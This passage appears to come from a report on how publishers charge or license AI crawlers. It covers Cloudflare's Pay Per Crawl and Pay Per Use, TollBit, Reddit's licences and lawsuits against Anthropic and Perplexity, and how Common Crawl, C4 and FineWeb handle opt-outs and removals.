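2. Cloudflare's server looks up the newspaper's setting for this crawler, finds "Charge", and withholds the story. It returns the code 402, "Payment Required", with the line `crawler-price: USD 0.01`.
3. If the crawler's software accepts the price, it repeats the request and adds `crawler-exact-price: USD 0.01`.
4. The server checks the signature and the offer, then delivers the story with the line `crawler-charged: USD 0.01`.
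5. Cloudflare adds up the charges, bills the operator through Stripe, and pays the newspaper monthly.

A crawler can save a round trip by sending a price limit with its first request, in the `crawler-max-price` header. If the limit is $0.05 and the newspaper charges $0.01, the crawler gets the story and pays $0.01. If the newspaper charges $0.10, the crawler gets a 402 reply with that price and can decide whether to pay it.

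Crawler operators pay only for successful deliveries. But they pay the same price again to refetch an unchanged story, and Cloudflare leaves them to limit their own spending.

Cloudflare acts as merchant of record, meaning it is formally the seller and collects the buyer's money, so the newspaper and the AI company don't have to negotiate with each other. The newspaper can set a price even for a crawler whose operator has never registered. That crawler gets a 402 reply instead of the story, from which its operator can learn that the story is for sale.

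### Custom prices and the limits of the beta

At launch, each site had a single price for all its pages. *Pay Per Crawl (Private beta)* lists several options that Cloudflare added in December 2025. The newspaper's own server can now set a price for each page, so an investigation can cost more than a weather report, and the front page can be free. Crawlers never pay for robots.txt or the sitemap, which lists the site's pages.

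The December update also gave verified crawlers a list of the domains that charge them. Previously, crawlers had to find these domains by requesting pages and collecting 402 responses. Each crawler gets its own list because site owners choose which crawlers to charge. Cloudflare also began requiring crawlers to include their price offer in the signed part of the request, so that nobody can alter the amount in transit.

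Cloudflare's *AI Crawl Control* documentation lists a minimum price of $0.001 per crawl. A comparison of Cloudflare's plans, updated in April 2026, lists charging crawlers only under Enterprise plans with bot management, and site owners have to apply to join. Small publishers, who are least able to negotiate a licence, are therefore also the least likely to be able to charge per crawl instead.

Cloudflare applies its bot blocks before its prices, so a newspaper that turned on "Block AI Bots" in 2025 can't charge AI crawlers for its stories. It has to lift the block and then choose "Charge" for each crawler.

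Search crawlers are even harder to charge. Cloudflare warns site owners that blocking or charging these crawlers may hurt a site's search ranking. The newspaper could charge Googlebot, but unless Google agreed to pay, the effect would be the same as blocking it. Stratechery's introduction to a 2025 interview with Cloudflare's Matthew Prince called Google the ultimate decision-maker about the future of the web.

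Press reports can make Pay Per Crawl seem more widely available than it is. Cloudflare's documentation still listed it as a closed beta three weeks after Semafor's *Cloudflare puts prices on AI scraping* (July 7, 2026) said the company had recently rolled out what was in effect a paywall for bots.

### TollBit's paywall

TollBit, which produced the counts of robots.txt violations, sells a rival paywall that predates Pay Per Crawl. A publisher that uses it redirects AI bots to a separate subdomain, where a bot's operator can buy the page at a price the publisher sets. The publisher doesn't have to be a Cloudflare customer, but its server or content delivery network has to recognise a bot before redirecting it. With either service, a bot that passes as an ordinary browser isn't asked to pay.

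### What Cloudflare has published about payments

There is little public evidence of Pay Per Crawl's results. Cloudflare doesn't name any company that has paid for crawls, or give the number of paid crawls or the total that publishers have received, in its launch post, its payout documentation or *Making AI search smarter*, a July 2026 post by Matthew Conroy about the successor scheme. The prices in its documentation, such as $0.01 for a page and $3.14 for premium content, are examples rather than market rates.

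If the newspaper has 100,000 stories in its archive and ten companies each buy every story once at $0.01, it earns $10,000, or $1,000 at the minimum price. To earn much more, it would need higher prices, frequent repeat visits or many more buyers.

Charging may also reduce the newspaper's readership, because it shuts out every crawler that won't pay. A study by Rutgers and Wharton researchers found that news publishers lost about 7% of their weekly traffic after blocking AI crawlers, but those blocks were in robots.txt, so the result may not apply exactly to charging. If it does, a newspaper with a million visits a week would lose 70,000. At a hypothetical two cents of advertising income per visit, that is $1,400 a week, and the newspaper would have to sell 140,000 crawls a week at $0.01 each to make up for it. The study found no matching fall in how often AI answers cited the publishers,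 according to PPC Land (2026).

Cloudflare has publicly linked OpenAI with payment more closely than any other large developer. Prince called OpenAI "a good actor" in September 2025 and said it had discussed content licensing after Pay Per Crawl launched. On July 8, 2026, the two companies announced a pilot in which Cloudflare tells OpenAI's search system which pages have changed. PPC Land found no commercial terms in the announcement and no sign that publishers would be paid.

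By November, Prince was saying that OpenAI pays for these hints, according to Southern (2026) in *Cloudflare CEO Likens AI Agent Optimization To A New Version Of SEO*. That is evidence that an AI company will pay Cloudflare for useful information about the web, but OpenAI is paying to know when the hospital story changed, not for the story itself.

*Google's AI Payment Pilot Vs. Cloudflare & Microsoft Models* (Southern, September 2026) compares Google's pilot, which pays for contributions to AI, with Microsoft's marketplace and Cloudflare's two products. The four programs differ in how they pay, how much control owners keep, and what they report back.

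All of these schemes depend on AI companies choosing to take part, as MarTech's *Cloudflare rolls out a way for sites to charge AI crawlers* noted at the 2025 launch. MarTech saw Cloudflare's default blocking as their incentive. That incentive is strongest when a developer can't find the text elsewhere, and weak when, for example, three aggregators have copied a hospital story.

### From counting crawls to counting uses

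Conroy calls crawling "a crude measure of value". A company might crawl a page once and then cite it in thousands of answers, or crawl it repeatedly and never use it. At hypothetical prices of $0.01 per crawl and $0.001 per use, a publisher whose page was crawled once and used in 1,000 answers would earn $0.01 under pay per crawl and $1 under pay per use.

| What happens to the page | Pay Per Crawl | Pay Per Use |
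|---|---|---|
| Crawled once, used 10,000 times | $0.01 | $10 |
| Crawled 500 times, never used | $5 | $0 |
| Crawled 10 times, used 100 times | $0.10 | $0.10 |
| Crawled once for training, never shown in an answer | $0.01 | $0 |

At these prices, a publisher earns the same from both schemes when a page gets ten uses per crawl, and earns more from Pay Per Use above that.

Pay Per Use also moves risk from the AI company to the publisher. A newspaper earns nothing from the hospital story if nobody asks about the hospital, whereas under Pay Per Crawl the company pays for the story either way. Under Pay Per Use, income will probably go mostly to pages that answer common questions, and a local story that matters a great deal to a few thousand people may earn almost nothing.

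Cloudflare also had reason to stop relying on the number of crawls because it is trying to reduce that number. Many crawls are repeat visits to unchanged pages, and under Pay Per Crawl the publisher is paid for each one. If Cloudflare told the crawler in the table's second row that the story had changed only twice since its first visit, the crawler would need three visits instead of 500, and the publisher would earn $0.03 instead of $5. Fewer wasted crawls would lower everyone's server costs but also remove much of the income Pay Per Crawl could produce.

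### What counts as a use, and who counts it

Cloudflare named two partners for its first experiments in July 2026. The search service Ceramic.ai pays publishers who opt in when their content appears in its search results. The AI search company You.com lets agents buy a particular piece of premium content when they need it, without an advance commitment. Conroy expects other AI companies to bring their own payment models, so the newspaper would have to check what each buyer counts as a use.

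Ceramic counts each appearance in search results as a use, whether or not the source appears in the AI's answer. Conroy points out that an agent may search dozens of times to answer one question. The hospital story could therefore earn several payments for an answer that doesn't draw on it, or only one for an answer built almost entirely on it.

Pay Per Use entered beta on September 30, 2026. According to Cloudflare's *Pay Per Use* (2026), AI companies notify Cloudflare when they have used a publisher's work, and Cloudflare bills them, pays the publishers and supplies the reports. Southern (2026), in *Cloudflare Moves Monetization Gateway & Pay Per Use Into Beta*, also says publishers are paid for the uses buyers report.

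Cloudflare can count Pay Per Crawl sales itself because every page passes through its servers. Under Pay Per Use, the buyer does the counting, because nothing passes through Cloudflare when a search service shows the hospital story it has already stored. In his July post, Conroy describes no audit of the buyers' figures and calls the scheme an experiment.

Cloudflare could catch some errors from data it already has. If a company fetched the newspaper's pages every day for months and reported no uses, Cloudflare could ask why. Ceramic promises publishers a report of the top queries that led to their pages, the page and snippet shown, and the average position in the results. A newspaper employee could also test this report by searching Ceramic for the hospital closure many times over a week, then checking whether the report lists those queries.

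This test would expose a large omission but probably not a small one. If a company reported 9,000 of 10,000 uses, it would save $1 on the story, and neither the newspaper nor Cloudflare would be likely to notice.

### Whether payment by use covers training

Pay Per Use, as Cloudflare has described it, covers search and would be hard to extend to training. When a search service shows a story, its software can log the event. Training turns the story into small changes to the model's parameters, and every later answer depends on all the parameters together, so there is no separate retrieval of the story for a program to count.

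The developer could count how many times the story went through the model during training, but that number would be similar for most pages and a poor measure of what each was worth. Researchers can estimate how much a particular training text influenced a particular answer, but their methods are approximate and require a lot of computation. They also require access to the model and its training data, which most developers keep private.

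The newspaper therefore has to charge for training when the crawler arrives or negotiate a licence. Pay Per Crawl can charge a training crawler, but Cloudflare did not design it as a training licence. Cloudflare's 2025 launch post leaves open how to sell separate permissions for training, search and other uses. A crawler that pays $0.01 receives the page, but the payment doesn't specify what the operator may do with the page. A licence file in a format such as Really Simple Licensing could specify the permitted uses if both sides accepted its terms.

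The newspaper can approximate a price for training by charging GPTBot while letting OAI-SearchBot in free. With custom prices, it could also charge training crawlers more than other bots. Either way, the price of a single sale has to cover the story's whole value, because the buyer can keep the text and train later models on it.

The move to Pay Per Use makes this problem worse. Pay Per Use is meant to give publishers a better measure of value for AI search, where they are losing readers now. For training, publishers still have only Pay Per Crawl, which Cloudflare says it is turning into something else.

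### The Monetization Gateway and x402

On the day Cloudflare announced Pay Per Use, it also opened a waitlist for a more general product. *Announcing the Monetization Gateway* (Lohe, 2026) describes a way to charge for anything behind Cloudflare's network, including web pages, datasets and software services that AI agents call. The suggested prices range from a few cents for a web search to $0.99 for each customer-support problem resolved.

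The gateway uses x402, an open payment protocol named after the same "Payment Required" code. The buyer pays in stablecoins, digital currencies designed to hold a steady value against ordinary money. Cloudflare explains that a program using x402 doesn't need an account or subscription with the seller. A Pay Per Crawl buyer, however, has to register and connect to Stripe. Cloudflare has also proposed a version of x402 with deferred payment for Pay Per Crawl. Lohe argues that very small sales were impractical on older payment systems because collecting the money cost more than the sale was worth.

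By September 30 the gateway was in closed beta. Its early users included Cloudflare's own AI Gateway, Ceramic.ai and Stocktwits, a social network for investors. They were charging agents for tokens, data connections and software tools, according to Cloudflare's *Monetization Gateway beta* (2026). Lohe lists training data among the things agents should pay for, but these early sellers' products look more like software services than newspaper archives.

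### What a price does to the mix of sources

The best argument for charging is that publishers who can't charge will often block crawlers instead. If the newspaper blocks all training crawlers, models may learn about the hospital closure mainly from the hospital's press releases. If it charges $0.01, developers who think the reporting is worth that can include it, and the newspaper earns a little money toward its next story. Conroy makes a similar case for Pay Per Use, which he hopes will give people a reason to keep producing original work.

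Charging for crawls can still skew the mix of training data. Developers choosing among millions of pages will be tempted to skip paid ones when something similar, such as a press release, is free. This should skew the data less than blocking does, because some developers will pay, but in the same direction. The effect will be weakest for text that has no close substitute. Publishers of distinctive archives can charge more and still find buyers, while a newspaper that rewrites agency reports will struggle to sell access at any price.

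The main argument against charging is that it could limit good sources to rich companies. If every site charged, collecting a billion pages would cost $1 million at Cloudflare's minimum price and $10 million at $0.01 a page. A leading AI company could afford either sum, but most universities and non-profit projects could not. New competitors would also have to pay for text that the largest developers collected for free years ago.

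Owners can soften this by setting a different price for each crawler. The newspaper could admit a university's crawler free and charge OpenAI's. In its launch post, Cloudflare also raised the possibility of basing prices on how many users an AI application has. Someone has to decide who deserves such discounts. A discount for a public archive is especially awkward because commercial developers can download the archive too, so the newspaper would be giving away the text it was trying to sell.

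Charging also gives crawlers a reason to disguise themselves, because a scraper that successfully imitates a browser avoids the full price that a crawler pays if it signs its requests. The scraper saves more as prices rise, so publishers can only sustain their prices where Cloudflare or TollBit can detect most disguised bots. Pay Per Crawl is still in closed beta, so there is little evidence yet on whether these effects cancel out.

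### The record a paid crawl leaves

A paid crawl leaves much better evidence than an ordinary visit, which is logged with a user agent that anyone can fake. The paid request carries a cryptographic signature that identifies the operator and covers the price it offered, and Cloudflare records a charge when it delivers the page. The operator receives a confirmation with each page, which Cloudflare advises it to save, and is invoiced through Stripe.

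The newspaper sees less than either of them. Its dashboard shows which crawlers it charged and how often, and it can download these figures. But it has to ask Cloudflare's staff how much it has earned so far, according to Cloudflare's *Manage payouts*. Cloudflare pays monthly, but only above a minimum amount, so a site with few paid crawls may wait a long time for its first payment. Researchers and readers can't see any of these records unless one of the parties publishes them.

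The record gives the page's address, the date and the price, which is most of what provenance requires for the copy it describes. But it doesn't track the text into a training set. If deduplication keeps an aggregator's copy instead of the one the developer bought, the training set contains the newspaper's reporting under an address nobody paid for.

In a lawsuit, the record would prove that the developer had fetched the story, which is often hard to establish. But it could also work against the newspaper, because the developer could argue that it had paid for the story and that nothing in the sale ruled out training.

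## Reddit's licences and lawsuits

Large publishers and platforms usually sell access by negotiating a private contract with each AI company, rather than posting a price per crawl. Reddit, which hosts thousands of user forums on almost every subject, has sold access to its posts this way since 2024. It has also sued companies that it accuses of taking posts without a contract.

### Selling the archive and closing the site

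In February 2024, on the day it filed to go public, Reddit announced a licence with Google for $60 million a year, according to CJR's *Reddit Is Winning the AI Game* (2025). A deal with OpenAI followed in May, but neither company disclosed the price.

Reddit's February filing put its licences at $203 million in total, over contracts lasting two to three years. The Keyword's *Reddit explores new AI content-sharing deal with Google* gives that figure for licences with Google, OpenAI and others, but Reddit announced the OpenAI deal three months after the filing, so OpenAI's payments are probably additional. If Google's contract runs for three years, it accounts for $180 million of the total.

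Google and OpenAI receive the posts through Reddit's Data API, which lets other companies' software request data in a fixed format. The API delivers each post as a labelled record with its text, forum, time, score and place in the conversation, whereas a crawler's operator has to work out from the web page which comment replies to which. The scores are useful in training because they show which answers other users preferred.

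Around June 25, 2024, four months after the Google deal, Reddit closed its pages to other crawlers. Its new robots.txt disallowed the whole site to every crawler and linked to Reddit's policy on public content, as Willison (2024) noted in *Google is the only search engine that works on Reddit now*. When Willison requested the file through one of Google's testing tools, which uses Google's internet addresses, Reddit seemed to return a different version. Willison thought the licence was the likely reason but had no confirmation. Reddit said the change was unrelated to the Google deal and that some search engines would not make enforceable promises about how they would use its content.

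Reddit apparently served Google a separate version of its robots.txt instead of adding an exception for Googlebot to the public file. A researcher who downloads the public file will therefore record the site as closed to everyone, including Google, which pays for access.

### What the licences are worth to Reddit

Licensing is a small part of Reddit's business. In the third quarter of 2026 the company earned $847 million from advertising and $48 million from "other revenue", which includes data licences, according to Rijo's *Reddit ad revenue gains 54% to $847m as daily users stall* (2026). At its 2024 price of $60 million a year, Google's licence brings in $15 million a quarter, less than 2% of the advertising income. If Google's AI answers kept away enough readers to cost Reddit 2% of its advertising income, the licence would not cover the loss at that price.

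Reddit has been trying to change those terms. In September 2025 it was in early talks about a successor agreement and wanted deeper integration with Google's AI products that would encourage Google's users to contribute to Reddit, according to Bloomberg's *Reddit in Talks to Strike Next AI Content Pact With Google* (2025). According to The Keyword, Reddit also sought "dynamic pricing", which would tie payment to the value of its posts in AI answers, much as Pay Per Use does for web pages.

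By July 2026 the original agreement was close to its end, and Reddit's leadership was questioning whether it still served the company, according to Quartz (2026). The *Wall Street Journal* reported that Reddit was considering ending Google's access for AI training. Reddit's shares fell about 9% in three days, according to EMARKETER's *Reddit reportedly weighs ending Google content licensing deal*. The Next Web's *Reddit may cut Google off from its content* reports that Reddit's executives want the next deal priced by usage instead of at a flat fee. At the end of the month, Reddit's chief executive, Steve Huffman, complained about AI summaries, saying "people don't want a summary of reddit, they want reddit" (Bell, 2026, *Reddit's CEO sure seems frustrated with Google's AI overviews*).

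Reddit warned in October that its 130 million daily users could fall by a low double-digit percentage in the fourth quarter if referrals from search kept declining. The decline gives Reddit a reason to demand more money from Google. It also leaves Reddit with less to lose by refusing Google, especially as people who log in and use its app bring in more than 80% of what it earns from its audience, according to Rijo.

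### The suit against Anthropic

Reddit sued Anthropic in a San Francisco state court in June 2025. It alleges that Anthropic's bots visited the site about 100,000 times to copy posts for training, that Anthropic misled Reddit, and that it disregarded users' privacy choices. Rijo's *Anthropic loses bid to keep Reddit's 5 scraping claims in federal court* (2026) lists five claims, all under California law:

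- Breach of contract: Reddit's user agreement lets bots onto the site but forbids scraping, and Reddit argues that the agreement binds Anthropic.
- Trespass to chattels, which means interfering with someone's property, in this case Reddit's servers.
- Tortious interference with contract: Anthropic allegedly disrupted the privacy commitments that Reddit had made to its users.
- Unjust enrichment, or profiting unfairly at Reddit's expense.
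- Unfair competition.

Reddit did not claim copyright infringement because its users own the copyright in their posts. In July 2025 Anthropic moved the case to federal court, arguing that the complaint was essentially about copying and that federal copyright law therefore overrides the state claims. If that argument had succeeded, Reddit would have been left with a copyright dispute over works it does not own, and Anthropic could have pleaded fair use.

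American courts hold that federal copyright law overrides a state claim if the claim concerns the kind of work that copyright covers and the right it protects is equivalent to one that copyright already provides. A claim survives if it requires an extra element that changes its nature, such as a broken promise. In March 2026 Judge Trina Thompson accepted that Reddit's content is probably the kind of work copyright covers, but found that every claim depended on something more than copying. The claims concerned how and why the bots entered the site, strain on its servers, promises to users, and statements Anthropic had made to Reddit. The judge sent the case back to state court.

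That order settles only where the case will be heard. It states that Reddit's user agreement binds Anthropic, but Thompson was working from Reddit's allegations. Anthropic's lawyer called the contract "an allegation of a bargain" at the hearing. When Rijo wrote about the case in late September 2026, Anthropic had not yet had to answer the claims on their merits.

The contract claim matters most to other websites. If Reddit wins on it, a site could forbid training in its terms of use, and fair use would be no defence because it applies only to copyright claims. The newspaper could then enforce a ban through its terms page, which it cannot do through robots.txt. It would still have to persuade a court that a company agreed to those terms when its bot requested a page and nobody clicked "accept".

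### The suit over copies in Google's results

In October 2025 Reddit sued Perplexity, SerpApi and two other scraping companies in a federal court in New York. SerpApi sends automated queries to Google and sells the results as data. Reddit alleges that the defendants used Google's results to obtain posts they could not lawfully take from Reddit itself.

Google is allowed to collect Reddit threads, and its results pages show titles and passages from them. A scraper that copies enough of those pages can gather a large amount of Reddit's text without sending requests to Reddit, and so avoids most of Reddit's usual protections.

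| Protection | Scraper copies from Reddit | Scraper copies from Google's results |
|---|---|---|
| Robots.txt | Asks the bot to stay out | Reddit's file doesn't cover Google's pages |
| Network block | Can refuse the bot | The request doesn't reach Reddit's servers |
| User agreement | Applies if a court finds that the operator accepted it | Hard to apply, since the scraper never used the site |
| Copyright in the posts | Belongs to the users | Belongs to the users |
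| Law against bypassing technical barriers | Covers Reddit's own barriers | Covers Google's barriers, on Reddit's theory |

Reddit's main legal theory relies on Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which forbids getting around technology that controls access to copyrighted works. Anyone injured by a breach can sue, not only the copyright owner. Reddit argues that Google's defences against scrapers are such a technology.

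Reddit's complaint also says that the company published a test post that only Google's search engine could crawl, and that Perplexity's answers contained its text within hours. This is good evidence that Perplexity was getting Reddit posts through Google. Catching a training crawler this way would be much harder, because the site would have to wait for a new model and hope that it repeated the post. Law360's *Reddit AI Data Scraping Case Mostly Survives Dismissal* describes the posts as material for training Perplexity's models, but Perplexity said when Reddit sued that it only summarises threads and cites them.

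Mike Masnick (2026), who founded the technology policy blog Techdirt, argues for the defendants. He points out that users hold the copyright in the posts, that SerpApi scraped Google and not Reddit, and that none of the defendants had signed Reddit's agreement with Google. Techdirt's *Reddit’s ‘AI Scraping’ Lawsuit Is An Attack On The Open Internet* (2025) treats the suit as a threat to anyone who relies on public web pages.

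Google had filed a similar suit against SerpApi. In July 2026 a California judge dismissed it because Google had not plausibly alleged that its anti-scraping system worked with the authority of the people who own the content in its results, according to Law360's *Google's Copyright Claims Over Scraping Tossed, For Now*. Google filed an amended complaint in August that adds its content licensing terms, as Southern (2026) reports in *Google Amends SerpApi Suit With Content Licensing Terms*. Those terms could help show that the owners gave this authority. Reddit's case may have the same weakness, because its users own their posts.

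So far Reddit has done better than Google. On July 31, 2026 the New York judge largely refused to dismiss its case. MediaPost's *Reddit Can Proceed With Scraping Claims Against Perplexity, SerpApi* (2026) reports that the claims over posts taken from Google's results can go ahead, while Cammarota (2026), in *Reddit contro Perplexity AI, la causa sullo scraping dei contenuti prosegue*, reports that the judge threw out two secondary claims. The case was still running in November, when Perplexity gave up trying to hire the law firm Proskauer Rose. Reddit had objected that the firm used to represent it, according to Law360's *Proskauer Won't Rep Perplexity In Reddit Data-Scraping Suit*.

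### Newspapers that admit one buyer

Several large newspapers also open their sites to one AI company and refuse its rivals, but they do so publicly, in robots.txt. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025) found in *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* that the *Wall Street Journal*, the *New York Post*, *The Times*, *Bild*, the *Washington Post* and *Le Monde* allowed OpenAI's crawlers and explicitly disallowed others. They attribute the pattern to licensing agreements.

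The six papers represent fewer than six separate decisions, because a parent company can open or close several newspapers to AI companies in one negotiation. The first three belong to News Corp, which signed with OpenAI in 2024. The *Journal* reported that the contract could be worth more than $250 million over five years.

Robots.txt shows which crawlers a newspaper admits but not on what terms. The *Washington Post* announced a partnership with OpenAI for summaries, quotations and links in ChatGPT, but its robots.txt doesn't show whether OpenAI may also train on its articles. *Cloudflare tightens AI crawler controls for publishers* (Lagonsin, 2026) cites Cloudflare's count of more than 50 major agreements between publishers and AI platforms in the year to July 2026, but the count doesn't separate licences for training from licences to show articles in AI answers.

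### Who decides, and who can find out

Reddit's users wrote the posts, but Reddit chose the buyers, set the terms and kept the money. Its user agreement leaves the copyright with the users but gives Reddit a licence broad enough to pass their posts on to other companies. Users agreed to this when they signed up, many of them years before anyone trained a chatbot on forum posts. A newspaper's reporters don't choose its licensees either, but the newspaper paid them for the stories. Reddit users who object can delete their old posts, but this doesn't affect models already trained on them.

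Selective contracts also mean that two models trained in the same year may learn from different sources. If the newspaper licenses its stories to OpenAI alone, OpenAI's next model may learn about the hospital closure from the newspaper's reporting and from local residents' posts on Reddit, while a developer with neither contract has only the hospital's press releases. The gap is widest for recent events, because many developers still have copies of older pages from before the sites restricted access.

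People who use the two models could not discover this. The contracts are confidential, and Reddit reveals more than most sellers only because it is a listed company and must publish its revenue. Outsiders don't know how far back the licensed archive goes or whether Google must destroy its copies if the agreement lapses. A researcher who found that two chatbots described the hospital closure differently could not tell whether the cause was a licence, a filter or the way each company trained its model.

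### The case for licences

Developers and publishers have good reasons to prefer licensing to crawling. A licensed feed has clear provenance and delivers new posts as people write them. It can also report which posts users have deleted, so the buyer can remove them before the next training run. A scraper working from a saved copy doesn't get these deletion notices, which is part of Reddit's complaint about users' privacy.

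The money helps pay for servers and staff, but Reddit's volunteer moderators don't receive a share. The licences may also have increased traffic. CJR reported in 2025 that Reddit's traffic had surged since the deals, but Google was also ranking forum posts higher over that period, and search referrals to Reddit have since fallen. Without buyers, Reddit might have closed its pages to every AI company, and the newest models would have lost a large source of informal writing.

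These benefits go mainly to sellers with large archives and buyers with large budgets. Masnick objects that such charges for access, though meant for AI companies, also lock out everyone else.

A licence is also evidence only that the seller has agreed. If a Reddit user pastes the hospital story into a thread, Google and OpenAI receive it as a Reddit post, and Reddit earns money from the newspaper's reporting.

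## Common Crawl and the datasets built on it

Common Crawl, a non-profit founded in 2007, gives everyone the same copy of the web for free, unlike the private feeds that Reddit licenses to Google and OpenAI. It has been collecting pages since 2008, and its archive holds more than 300 billion, according to its home page. Several of the best-known public training sets come from this archive, so a newspaper that wants to control what models learn from its stories has to consider Common Crawl as well as each AI company.

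### What one release holds

About once a month, Common Crawl's crawler, CCBot, fetches pages for about two weeks, and the foundation publishes the result as a release that anyone can download. Common Crawl's *August 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026) lists 2.14 billion pages from 40.2 million hosts, collected between August 7 and 20. About 0.7 billion of the addresses were new to the archive. The release comes in several parts, with sizes given in tebibytes (TiB). One tebibyte is about 1.1 trillion bytes.

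| Part | Compressed size | What it contains |
|---|---|---|
| WARC files | 84.78 TiB | Each server's full response, with the page's address and the time of the visit |
| WAT files | 13.92 TiB | Data about the pages, such as their links |
| WET files | 5.84 TiB | The plain text of the pages |
| Robots.txt files | 0.14 TiB | The robots.txt file that CCBot received from each site |

Each Common Crawl release is a sample of the web. Common Crawl's crawler, CCBot, chooses from a list of more than a trillion pages (Common Crawl, 2025), and one release covers roughly 0.2% of them. CCBot visits more pages on sites that many others link to, so it tends to collect more from a national newspaper than from a small-town one. Even so, Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that a 2025 release had a similar mix of topics and languages to the million most visited sites, though with less adult content and more German.

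### How C4 and FineWeb filter the pages

Google researchers built C4, short for Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus, from Common Crawl's April 2019 release using simple automatic rules:

1. Keep only pages that a language detector rates as almost certainly English.
2. Delete lines that don't end in a punctuation mark, which removes most menus.
3. Drop very short pages, and pages with curly brackets, which usually contain code.
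4. Drop any page with a word from a public list of obscene terms.
5. Delete any run of three sentences that has already appeared.

The result still covered 15.9 million domains. FineWeb, which the AI company Hugging Face published in 2024, draws on Common Crawl releases from many years. Its software skips addresses on a blocklist, extracts the main text from each raw page, keeps only English text and applies further quality tests. It then removes near-duplicates within each release but not across releases, so the hospital story could appear in FineWeb once for every release that captured it.

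FineWeb-Edu, a smaller dataset, keeps only text that resembles teaching material. According to Bouchaud and Ramaciotti, Hugging Face had a language model score half a million snippets for educational quality, then trained a simpler program to score the rest from 0 to 5. Only snippets that score at least 3 are included. Since 2022, only 9.7% of FineWeb's tokens have met that threshold, so the filter removes more than 90% of the text even when no site blocks a crawler.

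These rules skew the mix of text even when publishers block nothing. C4's list of obscene terms includes the word "rape", so its fourth rule would drop a report that a hospital was closing its rape crisis centre. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti cite earlier research showing that such filters remove a disproportionate share of text from and about minorities. A researcher who finds little local reporting in a training set therefore can't assume that publishers' blocks are the cause. Developers can fix a bad filter by running a better one on the raw files, but those files don't contain the pages that CCBot never fetched.

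### One crawler for many developers

Common Crawl's text made up most of the training data for some well-known early models. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti put its share at over 80% for Meta's Llama and OpenAI's GPT-3. *US publishers tell Common Crawl to stop scraping and delete archive* (Tobitt, 2026) reports that *The New York Times* gave a figure of 60% for GPT-3 when it sued OpenAI. Both GPT-3 figures are correct because they measure different things. Common Crawl supplied over 80% of the tokens OpenAI had collected but 60% of those used in training, because OpenAI drew more often on its smaller, better sources.

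Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that in August and September 2025, 9.5% of the million most visited sites disallowed CCBot, Common Crawl's crawler, in robots.txt. The share was 10.6% for GPTBot, 9.1% for ClaudeBot and 8.9% for Google-Extended. Only 4.0% disallowed Googlebot, so at least 5.5% of the sites allowed Google's search crawler but disallowed CCBot.

A newspaper that disallows CCBot keeps its new stories from every university, start-up and linguist who relies on Common Crawl, as well as from OpenAI, whereas disallowing GPTBot applies only to OpenAI's training crawler. OpenAI may still get the text through its own crawler or a licence, but a small laboratory probably has neither. The newspaper can't allow the laboratory to use Common Crawl's copy and refuse OpenAI, because both download it from Common Crawl rather than from the newspaper's server.

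CCBot is also easy to block, because it identifies itself by name and Common Crawl publishes its IP addresses. Common Crawl has tried to persuade site owners that blocking hurts them. On its blog, it offers a free guide to staying in the crawl, and in a 2025 post it warned that many search specialists were keeping their sites out of AI search without knowing it.

### Old pages whose owners now refuse

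A robots.txt rule against CCBot doesn't affect copies already made. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti measured how much of FineWeb-Edu came from pages that CCBot is no longer allowed to fetch. For each release since 2015, they sampled 25,000 addresses from sites among the million most visited, then checked whether the site's robots.txt in August 2025 would let CCBot fetch each page. Over 20% of the tokens collected before 2024 came from pages that were disallowed by then. That is about twice the share of sites that disallow CCBot, probably because sites with a lot of good text do so more often.

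A developer who downloads those releases today breaks no robots.txt rule, because CCBot was allowed to fetch the pages at the time. Publishers object that in 2019 few of them could have known what the pages would be used for. Rich Skrenta, Common Crawl's executive director, told *The Atlantic* that people who didn't want their content on the internet shouldn't have put it there. Developers can also choose to exclude older pages from sites that now refuse crawling, as the makers of the Swiss model Apertus did.

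### What a removal request changes

Some publishers have asked Common Crawl to delete their content from its archive. *The New York Times* did so in July 2023, and that November a spokesperson said that Common Crawl had complied. On November 4, 2025, *The Atlantic* published an investigation by Alex Reisner, who found many *Times* articles still in the archive. According to PPC Land, the *Times* then said it understood that Common Crawl had deleted most of its articles and was working on the rest. Reisner also found material from publishers represented by the Danish Rights Alliance, whose removal request Common Crawl had confirmed.

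Slashdot's *Common Crawl Criticized for 'Quietly Funneling Paywalled Articles to AI Developers'* quotes Reisner as writing that the Common Crawl Foundation appeared to be lying to publishers and was masking what its archives contained. The foundation denied this the same day in *Setting the Record Straight* (2025), which explains that the foundation treats published WARC files as unchangeable.

| Where the story is | After the request |
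|---|---|
| Later releases | Common Crawl leaves the story out |
| Common Crawl's public search tools | The story no longer shows up |
| Releases already published | The story stays in the files |
| C4, FineWeb and other people's copies | No change |

The second row explains much of the confusion. Common Crawl's index lists each page's address along with the file and position where the page is stored. If a story's entry is hidden, a newspaper that searches the index finds no captures. The people who build datasets such as FineWeb still get the story for the use the newspaper objected to, because they process the files whole. Common Crawl says it designed the index for efficient search and not as legal confirmation of removal, but without the index the newspaper would have to scan 100,000 files for each release.

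Common Crawl could in principle write new files without the story. It would then have to correct the index, and researchers could no longer reproduce earlier results exactly from the same release. Cost is also a factor. Digital Content Next, a trade body for US publishers, says Common Crawl has sometimes confirmed that it was following removal instructions, then, after long delays, said that the expense prevented removal.

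Even full deletion from Common Crawl would not affect copies of the derived datasets that people have already downloaded. According to Longpre and colleagues, C4, RefinedWeb and Dolma have each been downloaded between 100,000 and more than a million times.

#### Paywalled articles

Reisner also reported that the archive contains paywalled articles. Many news sites send the whole article to the browser, then run a script that hides it from people without a subscription. CCBot stores what the server sends and doesn't run the script, so it keeps the full text. Common Crawl says it doesn't log in to sites or evade access restrictions. That is consistent with Reisner's finding, since CCBot has nothing to evade if the server sends the article to everyone. A newspaper can prevent this by having its server check for a subscription before sending the text.

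### The opt-out registry and the 2026 letters

In September 2025 Common Crawl began publishing the legal opt-out requests it had received, so that users of the archive would know about them. The list names domains, and FineWeb-Edu, for example, records the web address of every snippet, so its makers could use the list to delete all text from those sites. Common Crawl doesn't require anyone to do this.

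In its *Letter to Common Crawl* (April 29, 2026), the News Media Alliance, a trade association, complained that some members had been waiting more than two and a half years for their content to be removed. It noted that the link to the registry was one of 27 at the bottom of Common Crawl's home page, and that the registry didn't tell users to avoid the listed content. The Alliance asked Common Crawl to delete publishers' pages on request, forbid AI uses in its terms, and warn users of the registry that breaking those terms would have consequences. The terms at the time required users who trained AI on the archive to cover Common Crawl's legal risk, which the Alliance took as an invitation to train on it.

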